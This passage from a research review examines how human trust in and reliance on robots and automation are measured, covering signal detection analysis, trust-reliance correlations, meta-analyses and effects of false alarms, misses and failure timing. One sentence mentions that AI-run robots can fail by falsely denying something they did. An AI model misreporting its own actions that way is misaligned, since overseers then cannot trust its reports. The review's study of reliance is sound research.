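| System wrong | 24 | 16 | 40 |

People switch in 69 of the 100 cases, so the reversal rate is 69 per cent. They switch in 45 of the 60 cases where the system is right (75 per cent), but correctly keep their own answer in only 16 of the 40 where it is wrong (40 per cent). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* calls the first share relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. Ten of its 22 experiments reported the first, and nine reported the second.

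Signal detection theory, a method originally used to study radar operators, separates people's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to switch. The calculation converts each switching rate to a z-score, the point on a standard normal curve below which that share of the curve lies. People switch in 75 per cent of cases when the system is right, which gives z = 0.67, and in 60 per cent when it is wrong, which gives z = 0.25. The difference is their sensitivity:

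d' = 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42

A d' of zero would mean they switched equally often whether the system was right or wrong. Someone who switched 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 16 per cent when it was wrong would score about 2, so 0.42 is low. The bias, c, is the negative of the average of the two z-scores. Here it is −0.46, and a negative value means a tendency to switch.

After switching or staying, these people are right in 61 cases (45 + 16). They would have been right in 60 if they had simply adopted the system's answer every time. Two other groups with the same reversal rate could do much better or worse:

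| | Reversal rate | Correct switching | Correct staying | d' | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 69% | 75% | 40% | 0.42 | 61 |
| Discerning group | 69% | 95% | 70% | 2.17 | 85 |
| Undiscerning group | 69% | 68% | 30% | −0.05 | 53 |

A report that gave only the reversal rate would make all three look alike.

The original group accepts 60 per cent of the wrong advice, but if all errors are equally serious, switching to the system's answer less often would leave them with fewer right answers. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, people with a d' of 0.42 would do best by switching in about 84 per cent of these disagreements, and even then they would be right in only about 62 per cent. Their main problem is that they can barely tell good advice from bad. Better information about when the system fails might help them, but a general warning to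 be sceptical probably would not.

One hundred disagreements also give only an imprecise estimate of d'. If the cases are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this d' runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so the group may have no ability to discriminate. Collecting that many disagreements can take a long time. In the earlier example of the two exits, the person and the more accurate robot disagree in only 36 per cent of cases, so an experimenter would need about 280 cases to collect 100 disagreements. Experimenters should also calculate d' for each person where they can, because pooling people with different biases usually makes it look smaller.

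Readers need to check what d' refers to in a given study. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that research on diagnostic aids often uses d' for the accuracy of the automation's own diagnoses. Other researchers calculate it for the person and the machine as a team.

The same data can give different figures for overreliance and underreliance, depending on the denominator. One common measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept, which is 60 per cent here (24 of 40 cases). The formula in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* divides the same 24 cases by all 100 disagreements and gives 24 per cent. The corresponding figures for underreliance are 25 and 15 per cent.

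The review also found that researchers label the same behaviour differently. If someone switches from a wrong answer to the system's correct one, this is appropriate reliance under two of the three definitions in use. Under the third, which focuses on how far technology dominates people's decisions, it is "beneficial over-reliance". If the person and the system both start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, this is overreliance under the oldest definition, even though the advice may have changed nothing. A newer definition excludes such cases. Until researchers settle on one definition, studies will be more useful if they publish the full table of how often people switched or kept their answers, rather than only a score.

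### Signals from the body

Bodily signals appeal to researchers because they can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. They are also difficult to interpret.

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, which is better evidence of attention than of trust. It can show whether a supervisor looked at the robot's camera feed, but not whether they took in what it showed. Patton found that people who trusted automation more tended to look at it less (average r = −.31) and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. But that average comes from only two publications, one with 35 participants and the other with six. It also leaves out a study in which people had to click to see more information, and those who trusted the system more did so more often (r = .35).

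Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, a sign of arousal. *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of robotic limbs moving close to people's bodies, measured it with electrodes on the forearm. The researchers used the five seconds before each phase of movement as a baseline and looked for a peak one to five seconds after the phase began. They also gave participants the Jian trust scale afterwards. Using both makes sense because the sensor can show which movement people reacted to, which a questionnaire at the end cannot. But skin conductance can't distinguish distrust from surprise or excitement, and in a real fire people would probably sweat whether or not they trusted the robot.

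Pupils widen with mental effort and arousal, but they respond much more strongly to light. Pupil size can therefore be useful in a laboratory with constant lighting, but it means little when the light keeps changing, as it does for someone walking through smoke with a torch.

Brain imaging has similar problems. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity at the scalp and can time a reaction to a robot's error to within milliseconds, but it locates the activity poorly, and movement disturbs the signal. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity better by tracking blood oxygen, but it is slower, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Neither can identify trust directly, because the same brain regions are active in many other mental states.

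Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, recorded pilots' pupils, gaze and heartbeats but left them out of their analysis of trust because they considered such signals closer to measures of stress. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* adds that teams put together at short notice are unlikely to have the equipment to record them. Software that estimates trust from bodily signals doesn't avoid these difficulties. It has to learn from people whose trust is already known, usually from questionnaires.

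### How well trust ratings predict reliance

Trust ratings predict reliance poorly. Patton collected 25 correlations between the two from ten publications dated 1992 to 2022. The average was r = .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the differences in reliance between people. Weighting the correlations by the number of participants raises the average only slightly, to about .17.

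Individual results ranged from −.23 to .71, but the highest came from an experiment with only six people. In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Ranes and colleagues found the same gap among people used to high-stakes work. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four five-minute trials in which they handled four simulated flight tasks at once and could turn on automation for any of them. They filled in the Jian scale after every trial. Their ratings did not predict how long they used the automation or whether they turned it on, either unprompted or when a message suggested it. They were more likely to follow the prompts when their workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result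 agrees with the larger review.

Trust may predict some kinds of reliance better than others. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found that people who trusted a system more during training were later more likely to follow its signals to let something pass (r = .31), but not more likely to act on its alarms. This fits the idea that people heed a warning they doubt when ignoring it could have serious consequences, though one experiment cannot establish that.

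In the experiments by McGrath and colleagues, statistical models that included trust scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in whether people said they would use a system. But both the trust scores and the stated intentions came from questions about the same short description, which people had just read. *Does Trust Even Matter?* (2025) makes a similar criticism of research on autonomous vehicles, where the evidence that trust leads to use comes mainly from surveys. A manufacturer that finds high trust and strong intentions in a survey has learned little about what people will do in the vehicle.

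Noise in the measures weakens the correlation, but probably not by enough to explain why it is so low. McGrath and colleagues found a reliability of .94 for the Jian scale, where 1 would mean no random error. Even if the behavioural measure had a reliability of only .50, correcting for noise would raise the correlation from .15 to .15 / √(.94 × .50), or about .22. Trust would still account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in reliance.

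Much of the gap between trust ratings and reliance probably exists because reliance also depends on workload, self-confidence and whether people have an alternative. Trust questionnaires may also be too general. A crew member who rates a robot 6 out of 7 may have its usual work in mind, in which case the rating is weak evidence of whether they would follow it down a smoke-filled corridor.

The correlations also compare different people rather than tracking one person over time. Suppose one firefighter rates a robot 6 and another rates it 4, but both follow it equally often. After the robot makes a mistake, each lowers their rating by two points and follows it half as often. Trust and reliance have fallen together in both firefighters, yet comparing one firefighter with the other would show no relationship before or after the mistake. When experiments vary a system's reliability, trust and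 reliance do tend to change in the same direction, although Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance.

Repeated measurements can capture changes in trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment that relates the trust people report after one problem to whether they accept the AI's answer to the next problem when they disagree with it. This is a better test than relating behaviour to people's general tendency to trust, which did not predict reliance in earlier studies.

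*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of how competently people use AI, recommends keeping trust and reliance separate and argues that neither high nor low trust is enough to show good judgment. Trust is still worth measuring, because a record of how often operators use automation does not show how using it affects them. Patton points out that two operators can use the same automation equally often but have very different experiences. One who distrusts it but has to use it may be under more stress, and may watch it so closely that their other tasks suffer.

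## Choosing which factors and which people to study

Researchers with good measures still have to decide what to vary and whom to test. A single robot experiment may involve 30 people and one or two factors, so researchers usually look at many experiments together to decide where to start.

A meta-analysis combines the results of multiple studies numerically. Researchers search for every study of a question, exclude those that don't meet criteria set in advance, convert the remaining results to a common measure of effect size and average them, giving larger studies more weight. For example, if a study of 20 people finds a correlation of 0.50 between a robot's reliability and trust, and a study of 180 people finds 0.10, the plain average is 0.30 but the average weighted by participants is 0.14. Researchers then check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. If they do,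 the factor may matter much more for some robots or people than for others, and the average may not describe any of them well.

### The 2011 meta-analysis of trust in robots

For their 2011 meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues searched research databases and Army laboratory reports, and asked specialists for anything they had missed. They found 29 studies from 1996 to 2010. To be included, a study had to measure trust in a robot as an outcome, let participants see or work with the robot, and report enough data to calculate an effect size. These criteria excluded research on decision aids, and therefore much of the older work on automation.

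Ten papers supplied 69 correlations, which measure whether trust is higher where a factor is stronger. Eleven supplied 47 experimental effects, which are better evidence of cause because they compare groups treated differently. By the convention Hancock and colleagues used, a correlation (r) of 0.25 or an experimental effect (d) of 0.50 is medium-sized.

| Influence on trust | Average r (95% interval) | Studies | Average d (95% interval) | Studies |
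|---|---|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.26 (0.21 to 0.31) | 10 | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.89) | 11 |
| Robot, all factors | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.31) | 8 | 0.67 (0.48 to 0.85) | 8 |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (0.25 to 0.43) | 5 | 0.71 (none given) | 2 |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) | 5 | 0.47 (0.28 to 0.65) | 8 |
| Person | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.19) | 7 | −0.02 (none given) | 2 |
| Environment | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 4 | 0.47 (0.23 to 0.71) | 5 |

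The robot's performance had the largest effect by both methods. The two estimates are also close, since a d of 0.71 corresponds to an r of about 0.33 when the groups are the same size.

For robot attributes such as human-like form, the correlation with trust is almost zero, but the experimental effect is medium-sized. The robots compared in the experiments may have differed more than those in the correlational studies, or the two sets of studies may have covered different attributes. A later meta-analysis of human-like design, summarised in *Talking body*, also found a medium positive effect on trust.

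Hancock and colleagues write that the intervals for trust's correlations with personal and environmental factors both include zero. Their table supports this for personal factors, where the interval starts at 0.00, but the interval for environmental factors is 0.02 to 0.20. The experiments also found a medium-sized effect of the environment, so the evidence that circumstances affect trust is stronger than the text suggests.

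### Why a low average is a poor reason to drop a factor

These figures rest on very few studies. Only two experiments varied the robot's performance, though their results were close (0.71 and 0.74). The experimental estimate for people's characteristics also comes from only two experiments, and their results were far apart (+0.01 and −0.88). Their unweighted average is −0.44, so the published estimate of −0.02 is possible only if the first experiment had about 97 per cent of the weight, which the table does not explain. Whatever the weighting, two such different results do not justify concluding that these characteristics hardly matter.

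The interval around the main result, 0.25 to 0.43, is also misleadingly narrow, because it appears to allow only for chance. The five correlations for performance varied widely, and by the published figures chance accounts for only about 3 per cent of that variation. A rough interval that also allows for the disagreement between the studies, counting each equally, would run from about −0.2 to 0.9. Performance probably does matter most, because the experiments also suggest this, but the correlations alone don't establish how much it matters for any particular robot.

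Averaging over a category can also hide effects that cancel out. If expertise lowered trust (r = −0.20) and a trusting disposition raised it (r = 0.38), the average for "the person" would be 0.09, and an investigator who read only the average would overlook two factors worth studying. The overall r of 0.26 likewise averages whatever factors researchers happened to examine before 2011, so it isn't the effect of any particular factor.

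Hancock and colleagues warned against dismissing human characteristics. They listed training, operational experience, workload, self-confidence, existing attitudes to robots, culture and task complexity among the subjects with too little research. Nearly all the trust scores were ratings that people gave once, after a single interaction. Trust ratings predict reliance poorly, so a factor may affect ratings much more than it affects whether people follow a robot. It may also change behaviour other than through trust, even if it barely affects ratings, as workload did for the Army aviators who accepted more prompts to use automation when they were busy.

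### What later analyses changed

Ten years later, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, extended the analysis, keeping the three categories and identifying several more factors with statistically significant effects. According to *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), a study of older adults and assistive robots, the robot's performance and attributes still had the strongest influence in the new analysis, but people's personality, culture, expertise and comfort with robots now had significant effects too. So did two factors that the first analysis had not included: how useful people expected the robot to be and how satisfied they were with the interaction.

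People are usually satisfied with a robot because it worked well, so satisfaction may just be the user's opinion of the robot's performance. It may also result from trust. A fire service could not use satisfaction to choose operators, because nobody can be satisfied with a robot before using it. Expertise and culture are more useful for choosing operators because people have them before they first encounter the robot.

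Some researchers still use the older ranking. *Human–Robot Interaction in Indoor Mobile Robotics*, a 2026 review, lists the robot, the environment and the person in decreasing order of importance. That order reflects the studies available in 2010, so it is a weak reason to leave personal differences out of a new experiment.

The ranking may not hold for AI in general either. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) contrasts the 2011 result with a 2021 meta-analysis by Kaplan and colleagues, in which characteristics of both the person and the environment significantly predicted trust in AI. Hancock, a co-author of that analysis, presented it at a US National Academies workshop in July 2021. In the slides, *Trust in AI*, Hancock called the rigorous research "threadbare" and warned that a meta-analysis is only as useful as the studies in it. Kaplan and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed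 articles and conference papers, which may have made the average effects too large because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones.

Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effect sizes from 120 studies of trust in AI, about five times as many effects as the 2011 analysis. With that many studies, Yu could test whether an influence depends on how a study measured trust and on whether the AI had a body. Other analyses cover a single influence, such as people's vulnerability to a robot, the subject of McKenna et al. (2024). *From Tools to Agents* covers more than 119,000 people, but it concerns whether people accept AI, and people may accept a system without trusting it in an emergency.

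### Disposition, attitudes, gender and culture

People differ in how readily they trust machines they know nothing about. In *Trusting Robocop*, Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that this general readiness to trust matters most when people have little other information, as someone who first meets a rescue robot during a fire would. In *First impressions of a financial AI assistant*, users who trusted the assistant differed clearly from those who did not in their readiness to trust (r = 0.38), but not in age, gender, neuroticism or openness to experience.

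A questionnaire on propensity to trust should ask about machines. In *Propensity to trust shapes perceptions of comforting touch*, 152 participants judged people and robots in scenes where one comforted another. Participants more inclined to trust technology rated the robot as more trustworthy, while those more inclined to trust other people gave the human characters higher ratings. Researchers who asked only about trust in people might wrongly conclude that disposition is unrelated to trust in robots.

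A general readiness to trust machines does not necessarily increase trust in a system that performs badly. When McGrath and colleagues described AI systems that performed well or badly, people readier to trust machines consistently gave higher trust scores only to the systems that performed well. Readiness to trust was more consistently linked to higher scores in their other experiment, which varied the systems' integrity.

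People also differ in what they expect of automation. Some believe automated systems are nearly perfect, and Gallimore and colleagues cite three studies in which such people trusted automation more. Others think a system is worthless if it makes one mistake. A robot that is right 95 per cent of the time will eventually disappoint both groups, so an experiment in which the robot never errs can't show how their reliance will develop.

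Attitudes to robots may affect behaviour as well as ratings. Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, had a humanoid household robot approach people twice in a laboratory and recorded how close they comfortably let it come. They also measured anxiety, trust, negative attitudes to robots and readiness to trust automation. Their results support distinguishing people's general disposition from the trust they form in a particular robot. The distinction matters in training, which may change what operators think of one machine but not of machines in general.

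The evidence on gender is contradictory. Gallimore and colleagues showed 200 people, recruited online, a two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot let two men through, then turned a high-intensity strobe light on a third, who seemed confused and had tried to scan his badge again. The researchers left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. Women reported more trust in the robot than men did. But *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* cites studies in which men were more inclined to trust robots, and the study of the financial assistant found no difference. Gallimore and colleagues also review an experiment with a robot adviser in which men expressed more trust. Women in that experiment asked the robot to choose for them somewhat more often, though this difference could have been due to chance. Gender is therefore worth recording,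 but it is a poor basis for predicting what an individual will do.

Culture is harder to study because countries differ in many ways at once, including how much contact people have had with robots. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* compared Chinese and American participants and found that, in the Chinese sample, a general readiness to trust helped to explain trust in AI that had a body, much as it did for trust in people, but not trust in AI without a body. Results about trust in chatbots may therefore be of little use for predicting trust in robots, even in the same country.

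### Knowing a little about AI

Expertise in a task differs from experience with AI. A surgeon may be expert in an operation but new to surgical AI, while a programmer may be the reverse. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* reports that people who know more about the subject generally trust AI more, but that trust can rise and then fall as experience grows.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how people's reliance on AI in military decisions varies with their knowledge of it. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid it, those who knew a little would rely on it too much, and those who knew a lot would rely on it appropriately. The prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

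The survey covered 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still undergoing it. A control condition offered no suggestion.

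Horowitz and Kahn combined questions about familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge into one index of AI background. In their 2023 preprint, people with the least background had an estimated 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle of the index and 16 per cent for those at the top.

The rise is better supported than the fall. The published coefficients imply that the 16 per cent corresponds to an index score of 1, but the highest score in the data summary was 0.86. At that score the model gives about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. The model's curve peaks at a score of about 0.42, while three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The peak comes earlier in the unadjusted data, near the average score, so it is unclear how much people must know about AI before further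 knowledge makes them more cautious. The top of the index also does not represent much technical expertise, because only 25 of 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

More switching also does not necessarily mean more automation bias. Half of the types of suggestion were wrong, and each type was equally likely, so the adviser was right about half the time. Anyone who could do better than that should have ignored it, but participants had no way of knowing this, and some had just read that the algorithm was extensively tested. Even 16 per cent switching may be overreliance given the adviser's real accuracy, while 25 per cent may be too little given what participants had been told.

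These percentages include rounds where the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer, so they don't measure how often participants switched after the adviser disagreed. Because the adviser was right half the time, it would have disagreed in about half the rounds. Participants switched in 23 per cent of all rounds with human or AI advice, so if they switched only after disagreement, they did so in about 46 per cent of the rounds where the adviser disagreed.

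The direction of the switches is better evidence that background helps. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most background. The latter group seem to have been better at telling when to accept the suggestion, which a low switching rate alone could not show. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

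The experiment also shows why a study of trust in machines needs a human adviser for comparison. Women were about 3.5 percentage points more likely than men to switch after AI advice, and 3.4 points more likely after human advice. Without the second figure, a researcher could mistake a general difference in how people respond to advice for a difference in trust in AI. Describing the algorithm as fully tested made people with above-average trust in AI noticeably more likely to switch, but it had less influence on people with little trust in AI. A certificate of testing may therefore be less persuasive to operators who doubt a system than to those who already trust it.

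Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The nine-country results support this only for people whose reliance has already peaked. People who start with no background in AI may rely on it more before they rely on it less.

### Students, the public and professionals

Many experiments on trust use students or people recruited online because they are cheap and available in large numbers. Horowitz and Kahn defend testing the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from anyone else. They also cite research showing that experts and the public make decisions of similar quality, and they suggest that future research test people who work in national security.

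Their own results weaken this defence. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than guessing, and those who did better in practice were generally less likely to change their answers afterwards. Trained operators should be much better than the public at recognising aircraft, so they would probably change their answers less often too. Some of the evidence that experts and the public are similar comes from Tetlock's work on political judgment, a field where experts rarely get the quick, clear feedback that makes practice effective.

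Skill also changes how much people should rely on a robot. Suppose a robot is right 85 per cent of the time, students are right 70 per cent of the time and experienced fire officers 92 per cent. If all errors are equally serious and nobody can tell when they themselves or the robot are likely to be wrong, students who disagree with the robot should always switch to its answer, and officers never should. If both groups switch in 60 per cent of disagreements, the students rely on the robot too little and the officers too much. An investigator who tested only students, and so encouraged everyone to follow the robot more, would make the officers' decisions worse.

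Professional knowledge does not prevent overreliance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. It concludes that automation bias can lead "otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors". Because all the cases are accidents, they cannot show how often professionals make such errors or whether students would make more.

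Most laboratory experiments leave out the influence of an organisation's practices and orders. In 2003, failures involving the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the organisation's established practice of favouring the automated settings was also partly responsible. Soldiers work under standing orders and may have to justify overruling a machine, whereas students in a laboratory do not. Under the same orders, students might rely on the machine far more.

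Volunteers may also follow a robot for reasons that professionals do not have. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about being in an experiment. This supports the view that some experiments measure cooperation with the experimenter. An experienced pilot may be less eager to please, but may feel pressure to use a new system if he or she knows that the employer wants it to succeed.

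Students are still useful for some questions. If students miss more of a robot's errors with one display than another because it hides the information, professionals will probably also do better with the other display, though the size of the benefit may differ. How often students follow the robot is a poor estimate of how often a crew will. Students are least informative when the result depends on skill, training or responsibility for the outcome, as it does in much of the work of pilots, surgeons and firefighters.

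The best way to test whether novices can stand in for professionals is to give both groups the same system and the same cases, and to measure each group's accuracy without help as a benchmark. But professionals are hard to recruit, and small studies can miss real differences. With 17 people in each group, the number of aviators that Ranes and colleagues tested, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about one standard deviation. To have the same chance of detecting a difference half as large, it needs about 64 people in each group. A small study that finds "no significant difference" between the groups therefore does not show that novices can stand in for professionals.

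When only a few professionals are available, researchers can ask each one to judge many cases, changing the system's reliability or display between blocks of cases. This shows much more precisely how those individuals respond. It doesn't make up for testing too few kinds of people, so it helps to include recent recruits as well as veterans, and sceptics as well as people who volunteered because they like robots.

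## Testing the effect of competence and past accuracy

In the 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, performance had the largest average effect on trust, but only two of the experiments had varied it. "Performance" also covers several things that an evaluator can change separately: how often a robot fails, whether it raises false alarms or misses dangers, whether it fails early or late in its work with someone, and whether people watch it fail or only read a figure for its accuracy. An experiment that changes two of these at once can't show which one influenced trust.

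Researchers usually script the robot's failures so that all participants face the same ones. These failures tend to be obvious, such as a guide robot leading someone the wrong way. Robots run by AI models can fail less visibly, for example by falsely denying something they did, so scripted experiments may exaggerate how quickly people learn that a robot is unreliable.

### Being told about accuracy and seeing errors

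The easiest way to vary accuracy is to tell participants how accurate the system is, as Dzindolet and colleagues did in their experiment with photographs of a camouflaged soldier. Participants tended to rely on the computer routine too much, whether it was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time. The researchers suspected that accuracy might have mattered more if participants had received feedback after every photograph.

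Hearsay can influence people more than a system's past accuracy. People who have experienced many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, but Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that a rumour understating the false alarm rate could counteract this. An evaluator should therefore ask what participants have already heard about a system.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of how students at Cameron University responded to seeing an automated aid make errors. Students with little experience of the aid at first considered it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when this was unwarranted. A sentence in the instructions about why a robot sometimes fails can therefore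 change the result of an experiment on the effect of its accuracy.

People may not rely on an aid even after learning that it has been more accurate than they have. The 2001 Army report by Dzindolet's group cites an experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999) in which students learned after 200 trials that an aid had made half as many errors as they had. Of these students, 67 per cent still chose to ignore the aid's decisions. This was underreliance if all errors were equally serious and the students could not tell when they or the aid were likely to be wrong.

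People who work with a system for longer may react more gradually. In Lee and Moray (1992), participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of three subsystems automatically or by hand, and one subsystem failed from time to time. Trust rose with experience, fell after faults and then recovered. In a dissertation on the same simulated plant, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) found that a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. A single questionnaire straight after a fault could therefore miss part of the effect.

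Behaviour changed less than trust did. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the plant's operators rarely switched a subsystem between automatic and manual control during a session, even after it failed. Yet Lee explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in the use of the automatic controllers with a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias. Both findings can hold if much of the variation was between operators who habitually preferred automation and those who habitually preferred manual control. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Recording only whether the automation was on would have missed this response.

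### False alarms and missed dangers

Two systems with the same overall accuracy can call for opposite behaviour from their users. Suppose two alarms each monitor 1,000 occasions, 200 of them dangerous, and each makes 100 errors. One alarm's errors are all false alarms, and the other's are all misses.

| | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers detected | 200 | 100 |
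| Dangers missed | 0 | 100 |
| False alarms | 100 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 700 | 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of danger when it sounds | 67% | 100% |
| Chance of danger when it is silent | 0% | 11% |

People discover a false alarm when they respond to a warning and find nothing, so they learn to respond slowly or not at all. If something goes wrong without a warning, they learn that the alarm can miss dangers and keep checking while it is quiet. This checking takes time from their other work, but it is justified if there is a danger during one quiet period in nine. Ignoring the alarm that gives false warnings is harder to justify, because two thirds of its warnings are real and a missed danger usually does much more harm than a needless response.

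In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, Sanchez argued that researchers had concentrated on error rates and almost completely ignored how errors are distributed over time. Sanchez used a simulated agricultural vehicle whose operator had several tasks at once. In results from the same line of research, published in 2014, operators whose aid gave many false alarms relied too little on its alarms and too much on the absence of alarms, while those whose aid missed many obstacles did the reverse.

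The effects of misses and false alarms are not always separate. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that misses mainly made people check more when the system was silent, while false alarms did this and also weakened their response to warnings. False alarms may have this broader effect because they are more noticeable. Each one interrupts someone, whereas a miss may go unnoticed if no harm follows. People may then conclude that a system that keeps interrupting them for nothing is generally poor.

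An evaluator comparing how false alarms and misses affect trust should keep overall accuracy equal and record how many errors of each kind participants noticed. If they noticed 90 of 100 false alarms but only 20 of 100 misses, trust may fall more after false alarms only because participants noticed more of them.

### Whether an aid below 70 per cent is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined 35 results from 20 studies of aids that diagnose or detect something. They compared the performance of people with and without an aid, and related the difference to the aid's reliability. The line through the results showed no difference at a reliability of about 70 per cent, and people with a less reliable aid generally did worse than people without one. Performance depended more on the aid's reliability when workload was high, presumably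 because busy people had less capacity to check it.

A poor aid worsens people's performance when they follow it too often, or when reading and checking it takes attention they need elsewhere. If they are free to ignore the aid, they could in principle avoid this harm by working as they would have without it. The 70 per cent figure therefore describes how people in those 20 studies typically behaved, not a property of the machines.

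The threshold for a particular system also depends on how accurate people are without help, because always following an aid improves their results only if the aid is more accurate than they are. People who ignore the aid when they are sure of their own answer may benefit even if it is less accurate than they are.

Overall reliability is also misleading when danger is rare. If one occasion in 100 is dangerous, a device that never sounds an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time but useless. The 70 per cent rule is easiest to interpret when danger is about as common as safety and when missed dangers and false alarms do about equal harm, which is seldom true of emergencies. Evaluators would learn more by testing people with and without the system, in the conditions where it will be used, than by checking whether its accuracy exceeds 70 per cent.

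Later work on trust gives the 70 per cent figure some indirect support. In two experiments published in 2024, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image with the help of automated recommendations, and changed the system's reliability over 300 trials. Trust fell when reliability dropped from 100 to 50 per cent, but it also fell when reliability improved from 50 to 100 per cent. It rose only when the system started at 70 per cent and improved. These results suggest that an organisation that fields a poor system and improves it later may not regain its users' trust. They don't show that 70 per cent is a sharp boundary, because the researchers did not test starting points between 50 and 70 per cent.

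### Early failures, late failures and bad outcomes

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had 24 people operate a partly autonomous robot and lowered its reliability at different points in the run. Participants could switch between levels of autonomy. The drops in reliability affected their trust, when and how often they switched, and how well they thought they had performed. But their trust was more strongly related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. Evaluators should therefore record the operator's mistakes as well as the robot's, since someone who has driven badly may rate the robot differently after an identical robot failure.

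In that experiment, participants rated their trust after each run, when the latest events may be easiest to remember. Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, therefore asked people about their trust while they were operating the robot. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but much of that loss did not appear in ratings taken after the run. Trust also had inertia, lagging behind changes in the robot's reliability. When the robot displayed how confident it was, people changed how they shared control with it, but not because their trust had changed.

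A hidden loss of trust matters if people make important choices early. A firefighter who sees a robot fail in the first two minutes may send it away and never see the eight minutes of good work that would have restored trust in it. Laboratory participants often have to finish the run, so an experiment on timing should let people stop using the robot and should report when they do.

An error's timing matters, and so does the harm it causes or could cause. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions* used an interactive storyboard in which a household robot did tasks correctly, with small errors, or with big ones.

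*The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* reports that bigger errors went with a greater loss of trust.

How much an error reduces trust can also depend on how the task ends. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people memorised images and then completed 40 recognition trials. In each trial they gave a first answer, saw an automated recommendation, gave a final answer and reported their trust. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. It also reduced trust slightly more when the person's first answer had been right, though the evidence for this was weaker. Judging the automated aid by the final outcome is partly a mistake, since a wrong recommendation is equally wrong whether or not the person catches it. A crew that catches most of a robot's errors may trust it too much because nothing bad has happened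 yet.

### When people abandon a faulty machine and when they keep using it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave the name "algorithm aversion" to people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In their forecasting experiments, people who had seen an algorithm perform were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

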